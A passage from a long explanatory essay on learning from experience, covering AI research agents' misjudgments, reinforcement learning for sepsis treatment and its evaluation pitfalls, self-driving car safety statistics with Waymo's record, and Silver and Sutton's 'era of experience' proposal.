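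The agents misjudged how much evidence it takes to give up an idea. They treated failures in experiments that often miss good ideas as though the experiments rarely missed them. Suppose an idea has an even chance of being right, and a small experiment would detect a good idea only 30% of the time and wrongly approve a bad one 5% of the time. If the idea fails that test, the chance that it is right falls only from 50% to 42%. If the experiment could instead detect a good idea 90% of the time, a failure would lower the chance to about 10%.

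The agents also failed to recognize when they needed to start a whole project over. AI reviewers read their drafts repeatedly, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The reviews contained most of the objections that the human experts later raised, along with many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them had publicly doubted that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The task required a finished paper, which may have pushed the agents towards writing up a negative result. But a rerun of the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software had similar faults, although the agent found more realistic data. More capable models have appeared since.

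Agents have done much better on AI research tasks that are scored automatically. Kirgis and colleagues cite several cases in which agents beat human experts, including one where the goal was to train a small language model faster. GPT-5 also had a score in Ginkgo's laboratory, which was the cost in dollars per gram. The agents in the two research projects had to decide what would count as progress.

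### How scientists compare

None of these projects gave human scientists the same task, equipment and budget, so any comparison is indirect. AI is faster at planning, however. *La Agente Óptima* cites a catalysis campaign in which people spent 34.7 hours thinking about 160 experiments, while an agent needed about one hour and completed experiments twice as fast.

People chose the question every time. They gave A-Lab its list of compounds, GPT-5 its target and the research agents their topics. The results therefore can't show whether an AI system would pick a question worth months of work.

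AI systems have a mixed record of noticing anomalies. In one of A-Lab's X-ray patterns, the software's explanation accounted for almost none of one peak. Leeman and colleagues noticed this and suggested a known compound that would explain the peak. But A-Lab's own researchers and the journal's reviewers had accepted the software's explanation, so experts can miss such problems too. GPT-5 noticed that its measurements were too noisy. In the detector project, a replication seemed to reverse the agent's conclusion, so the agent checked the statistics and found an error. These anomalies were all signs that something had gone wrong. None of the projects tested the different skill of recognising that an odd result might be the start of a discovery.

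People also find it hard to know when to stop, and most of Wason's students announced a rule too soon. But the researchers who wrote the two original AI papers worked on their questions for months, while the agent studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five hours. Both Opus agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol made the opposite mistake and used up its budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left little for testing the best one properly. The agents could check their remaining time and money at any moment, but Kirgis and colleagues suspect that they misjudge what they can do with these resources because they learned from the writing of humans, who can't revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon.

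## Treatment plans for sepsis learned from hospital records

A system that recommends drug doses can't experiment on patients the way software running a robotic laboratory can try out recipes, because some of the doses would kill people. It has to learn from what doctors have already done, using hospital records of each patient's condition, treatment and outcome. These records are plentiful, but doctors had reasons for the treatments they chose, and those reasons can make a good treatment look bad.

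Much of this research concerns sepsis, in which the body damages its own organs while responding to an infection. As *Artificial intelligence in health care* explains, doctors have traditionally given fluids through a drip until the patient's blood pressure stops improving, then added vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Patients who need vasopressors because fluids aren't enough are in septic shock, and more than 40% of them die in hospital. Too much fluid can do harm, and doctors still disagree about the right balance between fluids and vasopressors.

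### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, described a system that learned how much of each treatment to give. They used records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital, taking up to 72 hours from each and dividing them into four-hour steps. They built the system as follows:

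1. **States.** Each step comes with 48 pieces of information, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A program sorts the steps into 750 groups of similar ones, called states.
2. **Choices.** There are five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor, including none, which makes 25 combinations.
3. **Consequences.** The program counts how often patients in each state who received each combination moved to each of the other states. It ignores any move that it has seen fewer than five times, so that it can't recommend something doctors almost never tried.
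4. **Reward.** A patient who is alive after 90 days earns +100, and one who dies earns −100. Nothing else counts.
5. **Policy.** The program works out which combination has the highest expected reward in each state.

The counts in the third step form a world model, and the system practises only inside it. The only real trials were the treatments doctors had already given.

The researchers built 500 versions, chose one that scored well on patients it hadn't learned from, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to other American intensive care units. Its policy scored 84.5, and the doctors' treatment scored 56.9. It would have had patients on vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% under their doctors, and would have given less fluid. The researchers reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give doses close to the recommended ones, and rose the further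 the doses were above or below them.

### Sicker patients get more drugs

These results may partly reflect confounding, in which a hidden common cause makes an action look better or worse than it is. In intensive care, the usual common cause is how ill the patient is. Sicker patients receive more drugs, and they also die more often. With invented figures, the records might look like this:

| | Low dose | High dose |
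|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 80 of 800 die (10%) | 16 of 200 die (8%) |
| Severely ill | 100 of 200 die (50%) | 320 of 800 die (40%) |
| All patients | 180 of 1,000 die (18%) | 336 of 1,000 die (34%) |

The high dose is better for both groups, but patients who receive it die almost twice as often overall because most of them were already severely ill. A system trained only on the bottom row would learn to withhold the drug.

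The remedy is to compare patients who were equally ill, but this works only if the records show how ill they were. A doctor may raise a dose because a patient looks grey or is getting worse quickly, and may not write down the reason. Statistics alone can't show whether the records include everything that mattered.

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues describe the problem in a similar system they trained on sepsis records. It tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the system's estimates favored an approach doctors had rarely tried.

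The learned policy also depends on how the system groups patients. Gottesman and colleagues sorted their records into 100 states, then repeated the sorting four times, changing only the random starting point. The resulting policies agreed with the original one on only 26% of treatment choices.

### Scoring a plan that nobody followed

If researchers could put a new policy into practice, they could count how many patients survived. Off-policy evaluation is the attempt to estimate that number from records of patients whose doctors were following other policies. The usual method gives each patient in the records an importance weight. For each step of the patient's treatment, it calculates

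chance that the new policy gives this dose ÷ chance that doctors give this dose

and multiplies the results together. If the new policy always recommends a single dose, the top of the fraction is 1 when the doctor gave that dose and 0 when the doctor gave another. One disagreement is therefore enough to reduce the whole weight to zero.

Suppose doctors choose the recommended dose 20% of the time at each of five steps. About 3 in 10,000 patients (0.2⁵ = 0.00032) then receive the whole plan. Each of them gets a weight of (1 ÷ 0.2)⁵ = 3,125, to stand in for the patients whose doctors did something else. If five patients out of 10,000 match the plan and all five live, the simplest version of the method gives an estimated survival rate of 5 × 3,125 ÷ 10,000 = 156%. A common correction divides by the total of the weights instead of the number of patients. This gives 100%, which is possible, but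 the estimate still depends on five people.

The AI Clinician's developers used the corrected version and had their policy give the recommended dose only 99% of the time, which gives every patient some weight. But if the other 1% is spread evenly over the remaining 24 dose combinations, a single disagreement between doctor and policy still shrinks a patient's weight by a factor of more than 2,000.

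Each hospital stay involves many treatment decisions, and the doctor's choice can differ from the learned policy's at any of them. In Gottesman and colleagues' test set of 3,855 patients, the average stay lasted 13 steps, or about 52 hours, and only 25 patients received treatment that matched the learned policy at every step. Those 25 weren't typical, since their stays averaged only 3.7 steps, or about 15 hours. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched the treatment of just 167 patients.

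This can make a terrible policy look good. With one version of the method, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors appeared to do better than all the others, including the doctors'. The only patients whose care matched this policy were those who had received neither treatment, and most of them had never been in much danger.

Researchers can detect such errors more easily in a simulator, because they can run the new policy there and see what happens. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes such an experiment by Oberst and Sontag, in which estimates based on simulated sepsis records were too optimistic.

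The AI Clinician's score also looks too high. Each survivor counts as +100 and each death as −100, so an average of 84.5 implies that fewer than 8% of patients would die, but 16.4% actually died in hospital. The policy would have to prevent more than half of those deaths by adjusting two treatments that the patients were already getting. Komorowski and colleagues note that attempts to develop new treatments to reduce sepsis deaths had failed for 10 to 15 years.

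### What matching the advice proves

The finding that patients did best when their doctors' doses matched the recommendations doesn't depend on importance weights. But Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's developers, had already tested that kind of evidence. They plotted mortality against the gap between the dose patients received and the dose a policy recommended. For their learned policy, mortality was lowest where the gap was zero. The graphs for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone had the same shape, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable.

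If a policy never recommends treatment, the gap between the recommended dose and the dose the patient received is just the dose received. Patients with large gaps got a lot of the drug because they were very ill, so they die more often. The random policy gives a similar curve because most of the doses it can choose are tiny compared with those the sickest patients receive. A graph like this therefore can't distinguish good advice from bad, and it is weak support for the AI Clinician.

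### The critics and the reply

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that the AI Clinician article had a similar no-treatment problem. In most of the 500 versions, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors did. They argued that the scoring lets a policy avoid hard cases, because when a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the doctors but hardly affects the score of a policy that would have done something different.

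Jeter and colleagues also objected to the four-hour steps. Within one step, a patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover after a doctor gives a vasopressor. The average for that step may look normal, so the system could learn that patients with normal blood pressure need the drug. They then built their own version of the system. In the case they published, it recommended no treatment for several hours while the patient's blood pressure was dangerously low.

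The developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They said the system was a proof of concept and nowhere near ready for patients. They argued that the mistakes of Jeter and colleagues' version weren't evidence about the original, because that version used one-hour steps and had learned from only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. They also defended using survival as the only reward, citing trials in which treatments that improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels led to more deaths.

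The developers' reply answers the complaint about the single patient well, but it is less convincing about the scoring. They explained that the no-drug policy scores well because the method judges it on the healthiest patients, and argued that the AI Clinician can't benefit in the same way because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. But a policy can recommend plenty of drugs and still be scored on an unusual group of patients.

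They also reported that when their world model simulated the doctors' own choices, it predicted a mortality of 22.47%, almost exactly the 22.5% in the records. This check is useful, but it only tests the model on choices that doctors usually made. In about a third of the 750 states, no more than 5% of patients had received the treatment the AI Clinician recommends.

Both sides wanted tests on patients before anyone used such a system. In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's developers, advise readers of such studies to ask whether the system had all the information doctors used, how many patients the score really depends on, and whether the policy would behave as intended in a real hospital. They conclude that learning from records is most reliable for refining what doctors already do. A policy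 close to existing practice matches the treatment of more patients in the records, so researchers can judge it better, but it has less room to improve on that practice.

### When to start vasopressin

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) later studied a much narrower decision in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*. Patients in septic shock usually get the vasopressor norepinephrine first, and doctors may add a second drug, vasopressin. The researchers used data from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals to train a system to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin. The system's reward combined survival with changes in blood pressure, organ failure and other signs, so some of its feedback came before the end of a patient's stay.

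The researchers tested the rule on records of 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals:

| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at that point (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

After adjusting for recorded differences between patients, the researchers found that the odds of death were 19% lower when doctors' decisions matched the rule. If the treatment caused all of that difference, it would lower a 40% risk of dying to about 35%.

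This is better evidence than the AI Clinician's dose graph. The researchers adjusted for how ill patients were as their condition changed. They also ran the same analysis on whether a death fell in an odd or an even hour, which the rule couldn't have affected, and found no significant link, as expected. Simpler rules, such as starting vasopressin above a certain dose of norepinephrine, also did worse than the learned one.

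However, a hidden variable could explain the whole result if it were linked to both following the rule and the risk of death by a factor of about 1.46, which isn't very large. For example, Kalimouttou and colleagues suggest that doctors who start vasopressin early may also be watching their patients more closely, which could save lives whatever the drug does. The result also lost statistical significance when the researchers used two-hour steps or gave every part of the reward the same weight.

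The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review of the study for intensive care doctors, notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant reduction in deaths. None of them tested this rule for when to start the drug, so the rule could still be right. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care doctor quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, says the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

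### Tests on doctors instead of patients

Kalimouttou and colleagues wrote that the rule would need randomised trials before doctors used it to treat patients. According to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*, the researchers plan to introduce it in clinical settings. But as of October 2026, no randomised trial seems to have reported whether patients do better when a learned sepsis policy guides their treatment.

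The closest evidence comes from a randomised experiment on doctors, reported in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first scored an AI system on the records of 6,928 patients. It did better than the doctors overall, but not in some kinds of complex case, where doctors would most want help. The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians written descriptions of up to six complex cases, and five sepsis experts judged the possible treatments.

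Without AI advice, the physicians chose a treatment that the experts considered optimal 47.1% of the time. Always following the system's single recommendation would have lowered this to 31.8%. Physicians who saw that recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, apparently because some of them used poor advice as a starting point and adjusted it. The improvement over physicians without advice could be due to chance.

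The experiment also shows that the human standard is uncertain. Physicians without advice chose, as a group, an average of nearly eight different treatments for the same case. They learn from experience too, but that experience is confounded in the same way as the records.

### Trial and error with rules

A randomised trial avoids confounding by assigning treatments at random. If a computer assigns half the patients to each of two doses this way, the very ill and the mildly ill will be divided about equally between the two groups, and so will patients who differ in ways nobody recorded. Any large difference in deaths is then probably due to the dose.

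REMAP-CAP, an international trial that began enrolling intensive care patients in 2016, tests treatments for severe pneumonia, a common cause of sepsis. An ordinary trial usually assigns patients to each treatment in the same proportions until it ends, even if one treatment seems to be doing better. REMAP-CAP can change the proportions as results come in. Its leaders include Anthony Gordon, who helped develop the AI Clinician, and Derek Angus, who co-wrote the vasopressin study.

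The trial starts by assigning equal numbers of patients to each treatment. At planned intervals, statisticians use the results to calculate how likely each treatment is to be the best, and the computer assigns more new patients to the treatments that are doing better. Suppose 30 of 100 patients have died on treatment A and 40 of 100 on treatment B. The probability that A is better is then about 93%, so most new patients would get A. Some would still get B, in case its higher death rate was due to chance.

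The investigators report a result when the probability passes a threshold set in advance. During the Covid-19 pandemic, REMAP-CAP tested two arthritis drugs on critically ill patients. Its investigators reported in 2021 that 28% of patients who received tocilizumab (98 of 350) and 22% of those who received sarilumab (10 of 45) died in hospital, compared with 36% of those who received neither (142 of 397). The trial can also stop a treatment that looks harmful. In 2022, it stopped giving critically ill Covid patients two types of blood pressure drug because of safety concerns.

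Changing the proportions can bring confounding back. If hospital care improves during the trial, a treatment given to more of the later patients will look better than it is, so the statisticians have to account for when each patient joined.

REMAP-CAP uses trial and error to compare treatments in patients who may die, and several safeguards make this acceptable. Doctors must be genuinely unsure which treatment is better, so that they never knowingly give a patient the worse one. Ethics committees approve the trial before it starts. Patients or their families give consent, although in emergencies some rules allow doctors to ask afterwards. An independent board monitors the results and can stop the trial, and a patient's own doctor can rule out a treatment that would be unsafe for them. By contrast, a reinforcement learning system that explored freely would sometimes choose doses that no doctor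 would consider.

An AI system can be allowed to learn by trial and error on real patients when its mistakes do little harm. In the REINFORCE trial (2024), a reinforcement learning system sent text messages encouraging people with diabetes to take their medication, and learned from their responses which messages worked for whom. The worst likely result of a badly chosen message was a missed pill.

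Trials are too slow and expensive to compare more than a few treatments at a time, while a system like the AI Clinician can choose from 25 combinations at every step. One sensible approach is to use records to find a promising policy and a trial to test it against usual care. The vasopressin rule would suit this well because it involves a single yes-or-no decision. A trial would need about 1,470 patients in each group to detect a fall in deaths from 40% to 35%, by the formula in the first section, and many more if doctors often ignored the advice. In Sivaraman and colleagues' experiment, physicians who saw a single recommendation chose exactly that treatment only 27% of the time.

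## Self-driving cars and accidents too rare to learn from

A trial with about 3,000 patients can show whether a treatment for septic shock saves lives, because many of those patients die. Road deaths are far rarer. The United States had 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven in 2013.

Suppose a company has two versions of its driving software, one that kills people at that rate and one that kills them at twice that rate. If each drives a million miles, there is about a 97% chance that neither kills anyone, which would leave the company with no deaths to compare. If the deadlier version also finishes trips a little sooner, a system rewarded for fast trips without accidents will probably learn to choose it.

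### The rule of three

Statisticians have a rule of thumb for how much a perfect record proves. If something hasn't happened in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The rule comes from asking how high the chance of an accident per trial, p, could be if a perfect record still had a 5% chance of turning up:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

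*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from the research institute RAND, used this reasoning to calculate how far self-driving cars would have to drive without killing anyone to show that they were no worse than the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The distance is 3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million, or about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than 12 years to cover it. Paddock told the trade site GlobalSpec that the most any developer had logged at the time was about 1.3 million miles.

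A single death during testing would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than people, rather than just no worse, would take more than 10 billion miles.

### Substitutes for waiting

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers also needed other kinds of evidence. There are several kinds, and each depends on an assumption that may be wrong.

A simulator can produce dangerous events as often as its designers like. Suppose a driver swerves into the next lane without warning once in 100,000 encounters. The simulator can make this happen once in 100 encounters and count each resulting crash as a thousandth of a crash. The developer then needs far less driving to estimate the real crash rate. But the estimate is right only if the designers know how often people swerve and the simulated drivers react as real ones would.

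*TeraSim* (2025) describes a test of this kind on Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. In about 6,000 runs, Autoware crashed roughly four times per 1,000 miles, more than 2,000 times the rate for an average human driver. The simulator gave the software the exact position of everything around the car, so the test covered its planning but not its ability to detect objects. A result this bad is useful even if the simulator is inaccurate, but relying on a good result would require much more trust in the simulator.

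Developers can also replay near misses. When the safety driver in a test car takes over, developers can rerun the moment in a simulator with the software still in control. Schwall and colleagues at the robotaxi company Waymo did this in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). Over about 6.1 million miles, they counted 18 real collisions and another 29 that would probably have happened if the safety driver hadn't taken over. The second count assumes that the researchers can predict what the other driver would have done next.

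Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of them when it replaced the driver who had to respond. But people caused all of these crashes, so the test can't reveal mistakes that only a self-driving car would make.

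A third approach is to count milder collisions, which are common enough to measure, and assume that deaths will fall along with them. In a mailing-list post about the RAND study, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, the safety engineer Bishop (2016) estimated that a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates. He argued that seat belts and airbags would still prevent deaths in most crashes, whether a person or a computer was driving.

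Seat belts don't protect pedestrians, though, and a self-driving car may make a survivable accident worse. In 2023, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, and the robotaxi then dragged the person along the road. Counting collisions would give this one the same weight as any other.

Finally, a company can release its cars in stages, first with a person at the wheel, then without one in a small area, then in a larger one. Waymo's driverless cars covered 74,000 miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024. A serious fault does less harm while few cars are on the road, but a company that expands has to assume that the next stage will resemble the last. Waymo's main cities get hardly any snow, so its record there is weak evidence of how its cars would drive in a Boston winter. New software raises the same problem, since a fault that causes one crash every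 10 million miles probably won't show up in the first million.

### Waymo's record

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. That is almost exactly the distance RAND calculated, but its calculation also requires that nobody dies. *Are Autonomous Cars More Dangerous Than Uber Drivers?*, in the magazine City Journal, counts two fatal crashes in roughly the first 220 million miles. Nobody in a Waymo car died in either crash.

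By a rough calculation, those two crashes are only weak evidence of how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers. On ordinary roads in and around four of Waymo's cities, human drivers have about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so they would have about five in 220 million miles. A driver with that risk would have two or fewer over the same distance about 14% of the time. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths separately.

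Milder crashes give a much clearer result. The company's comparison covers all crashes on ordinary streets, whoever was at fault:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reported an injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Someone suffered a serious injury or died | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row represents about three crashes, whereas human drivers would have had about 58. Even if Waymo had missed a few crashes, the difference would be too large to be due to chance.

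The improvement is greatest at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had 404. It is smaller for rear-end crashes, where Waymo had 88 and human drivers would have had 169. A car can avoid hitting the vehicle in front of it but has less control over whether the one behind hits it.

### Choosing the human drivers

Comparing these crash rates is hard because people and companies report different things. About a third of human injury crashes never reach the police, while Waymo has had to report even very minor collisions. In 41% of the collisions it reported, the vehicles' speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes with injuries or airbag deployments, and raises the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes. Without that adjustment, its 82% reduction would be about 74%.

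In *Rise of the machines*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 736 crashes involving self-driving cars from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of the crashes, including 64 involving driverless Waymo cars. Based on those 64 crashes, Waymo's crash rate over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024 was 68% lower than that of human drivers. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to the company's own figure.

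Results for individual cities depend heavily on which crashes and which human drivers are compared. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two figures cover different kinds of crash. Teoh and colleagues also included human drivers from across the wider region in their comparison, while Waymo gave more weight to the dense neighbourhoods where its cars do most of their driving and where people crash more often.

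The IIHS study has limits too. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and slower crashes do less harm. About half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty, so fewer people could be injured. The study is a preprint, its mileage figures come from Waymo, and two of its three researchers had earlier worked with Waymo staff on guidelines for such comparisons. Still, the study judged each crash from its description, which is a very different method from Waymo's, so the rough agreement between their results is good evidence that the cars crash less than average drivers on the roads where they operate.

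The average driver is a fairly low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo also wants to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles those drivers cover. Newer cars also crash less, but this explains little of the difference between Waymo and human drivers. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars than for all drivers, and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent models.

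*How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, a report by the campaign group Open Plans and researchers at Hunter College, argues that robotaxis should have to match professional drivers. It originally claimed that Waymo's rate of deaths and serious injuries was higher than that of New York's taxis and ride-hailing cars. The researchers later retracted that comparison because of discrepancies in the city's data, according to an editor's note on Nessen's *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (2026). The report now calls Waymo's early record encouraging but says its cars need to drive more miles in more conditions.

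Even with perfect city data, the claim would still be weak because it relied on three Waymo crashes. *“Man bites dog” comes for robotaxis* (Miller, 2026) describes one of them, in which a Tesla travelling at 98 miles per hour hit a line of cars at a red light, killing someone in another car and pushing that car into an empty Waymo. Leaving out this crash would lower Waymo's rate by a third, enough to eliminate the reported gap. Rules for counting crashes shouldn't depend on the result, but a comparison that one crash can change this much doesn't support much of a conclusion either way.

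### Passing stopped school buses

Crash statistics also miss dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet hurt anyone. American drivers must stop when a school bus is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing and stop sign extended. In 2025, cameras on school buses in Austin and Atlanta recorded Waymo's cars driving past stopped buses. One car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that none of the cars hit anyone. These incidents would therefore not have appeared in injury statistics.

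Waymo updated the software across its fleet by 17 November 2025 and issued a formal recall of more than 3,000 cars in December. It also met the Austin school district to discuss collecting data on the buses' light patterns. But the cars kept passing buses. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that by late January the district had recorded 23 cases and had asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school.

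In one of the later cases, the software wasn't the only cause. On 12 January, a Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) takes this account from the preliminary findings of federal investigators, who also found that five other vehicles had passed the same bus. Those five presumably had human drivers.

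Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March 2026. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, isn't yet satisfied. In November it began investigating whether the recall had worked, because most of the cases it knew about came after the update, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* in The Straits Times. The lack of citations is encouraging, but it would be stronger evidence if the number of stopped buses the cars had met were published. By the rule of three, 300 encounters without a violation would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as 1%.

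### How people learn about rare events

Human drivers can't learn much about fatal crashes from their own experience either. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year for 50 years covers 650,000 miles. At 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, about 98.6% of such drivers will never be in one. If a driver has a habit that triples the risk, such as reading messages at the wheel, the chance of a lifetime without a fatal crash is still about 96%.

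Psychologists have seen the same problem in the laboratory. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, offered students choices such as a certain loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32. When the researchers described the odds, 36% of students chose the gamble. Other students learned the odds by pressing buttons and seeing what came up, as often as they liked, before choosing, and 72% of them chose the gamble. People who learn from experience tend to act as though rare events are less likely than they are.

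Part of the explanation is that small samples often miss rare events. Students typically took about 15 samples from the two options together. Someone who tries the gamble seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss. A 1-in-100 event has a 61% chance of not occurring in 50 trials (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that unlucky samples explained most of Hertwig and colleagues' result, and that the students judged what they had seen quite sensibly. If so, a machine with a perfect memory would make much the same mistake after the same few trials.

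When the rare event does happen, people may overreact. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot-stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid won't sit on a cold one either. Suppose people drop any plan that fails on the first try. If a plan works 80% of the time, one person in five will drop it and go on believing it is bad, because they never collect the evidence that would correct them. Someone whose first try succeeds may be too optimistic about the plan, but will correct that belief by continuing to use it.

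Something like this can happen to a whole industry. Uber's self-driving programme ended after a test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Cruise's ended after the accident in 2023. Stopping may have been right in both cases, since the companies had no low-risk way to find out whether their cars were still dangerous. But nobody will learn how safe their later cars would have been.

### What a fleet can share

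A fleet has far more experience to learn from than any one driver. Waymo's 271.3 million miles amount to more than 400 driving lifetimes, and the company can send a software update to every car. A hazard that occurs once in a million miles would have been encountered about 270 times by the fleet, while a person has roughly a 50% chance of never seeing it in a lifetime of driving. For such hazards, a fleet largely avoids the problem that Hertwig and colleagues described.

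There are still too few deaths to compare. A self-driving system also can't learn from an event that nobody recognises as a mistake. When the assistant in Michigan answered no, the car received wrong information about the bus, and it took a camera on the bus and a complaint from the school district to correct the record. The cars' own cameras had presumably filmed many of the same incidents.

Sharing can also spread a mistake. When one person misjudges a school bus, other drivers may still stop, but thousands of cars running the same software can all make the same mistake. During a major power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped in the road because the traffic lights were out, blocking other vehicles. Dozens of cars stuck for the same reason count as one discovery. The rule of three assumes independent trials, so a fleet's miles may be weaker evidence than the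 same number of independent trials.

The hot-stove effect could be even stronger in a fleet than among human drivers. If one person has a bad experience on a road, others keep using it and learn that it is usually fine. If a company responds to one accident by updating all its cars to avoid that road, none of them will collect evidence that the update was unnecessary. The company can avoid this by sending a few cars back with safety drivers, which is a form of exploration, or by testing the road in a simulator.

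People also share lessons, though more slowly. A new driver learns to stop for a school bus from an instructor and a traffic law, without seeing a child run out from behind one. Robotaxi companies keep much of what they learn to themselves. They must report their crashes to the federal regulator but not the miles they drive, and IIHS notes that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Outsiders can't calculate crash rates per mile for Waymo's competitors, so they can't tell which company's methods other developers should copy.

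## The proposal to train AI mainly on its own experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton propose that AI systems should now learn mainly from the results of their own actions. They argue that imitating people has taken AI a long way but probably can't take it beyond human ability in many important fields. By contrast, when a Waymo car passes a stopped school bus, somebody has to notice the mistake and engineers have to change the software.

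Richard Sutton co-wrote the textbook that supplied many of the examples in the first section. David Silver, his former student, led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* connects the proposal to Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson," in which he argued that the biggest advances in AI have come from giving machines a lot of computing power and little built-in knowledge.

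Silver and Sutton also claim that progress from human data alone is slowing, though they give no figures. Their other reason, that human writing can't contain a discovery nobody has made yet, doesn't depend on this claim.

### What would change

They propose four changes, and a health assistant illustrates most of them.

Today's chatbots mostly handle one conversation at a time and carry little over to the next. Silver and Sutton want each agent to have a continuous stream of experience that lasts for years. A health assistant could follow someone's sleep, exercise and diet for months, and accept a worse result this week for a better one next year. Silver and Sutton count any change in behaviour that comes from experience as learning, so an agent could learn either by changing its parameters or in context.

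Besides exchanging text with people, the agent would run code, use a computer as a person does, read sensors and operate laboratory equipment.

The AI's rewards would come from the measured results of its actions. Developers often train language models by asking people which of several answers looks better. Silver and Sutton compare this to an expert judging a cake recipe that no one has baked, and would rather ask someone who has eaten the cake. They worry that a system trained on experts' opinions can't find a plan that is better than the experts realise. Exam results, profits or the strength of a new material could show that such a plan works even if it looks wrong to the experts.

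Finally, the agent would plan with a world model. Before recommending a gym, the health assistant would predict how its user's heart rate and sleep would change, and it would correct the model whenever a prediction failed. Silver and Sutton point out that a system trained only on the thinking of a thousand years ago would have inherited its errors. People had to run experiments to correct those errors, and Silver and Sutton expect that AI systems will have to as well.

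### Evidence from games and proofs

The proposal's best examples are AlphaZero and AlphaProof, both from Google DeepMind. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, and some of the strategies it found changed how people play. Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported in 2018 that it played 44 million training games of chess. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many.

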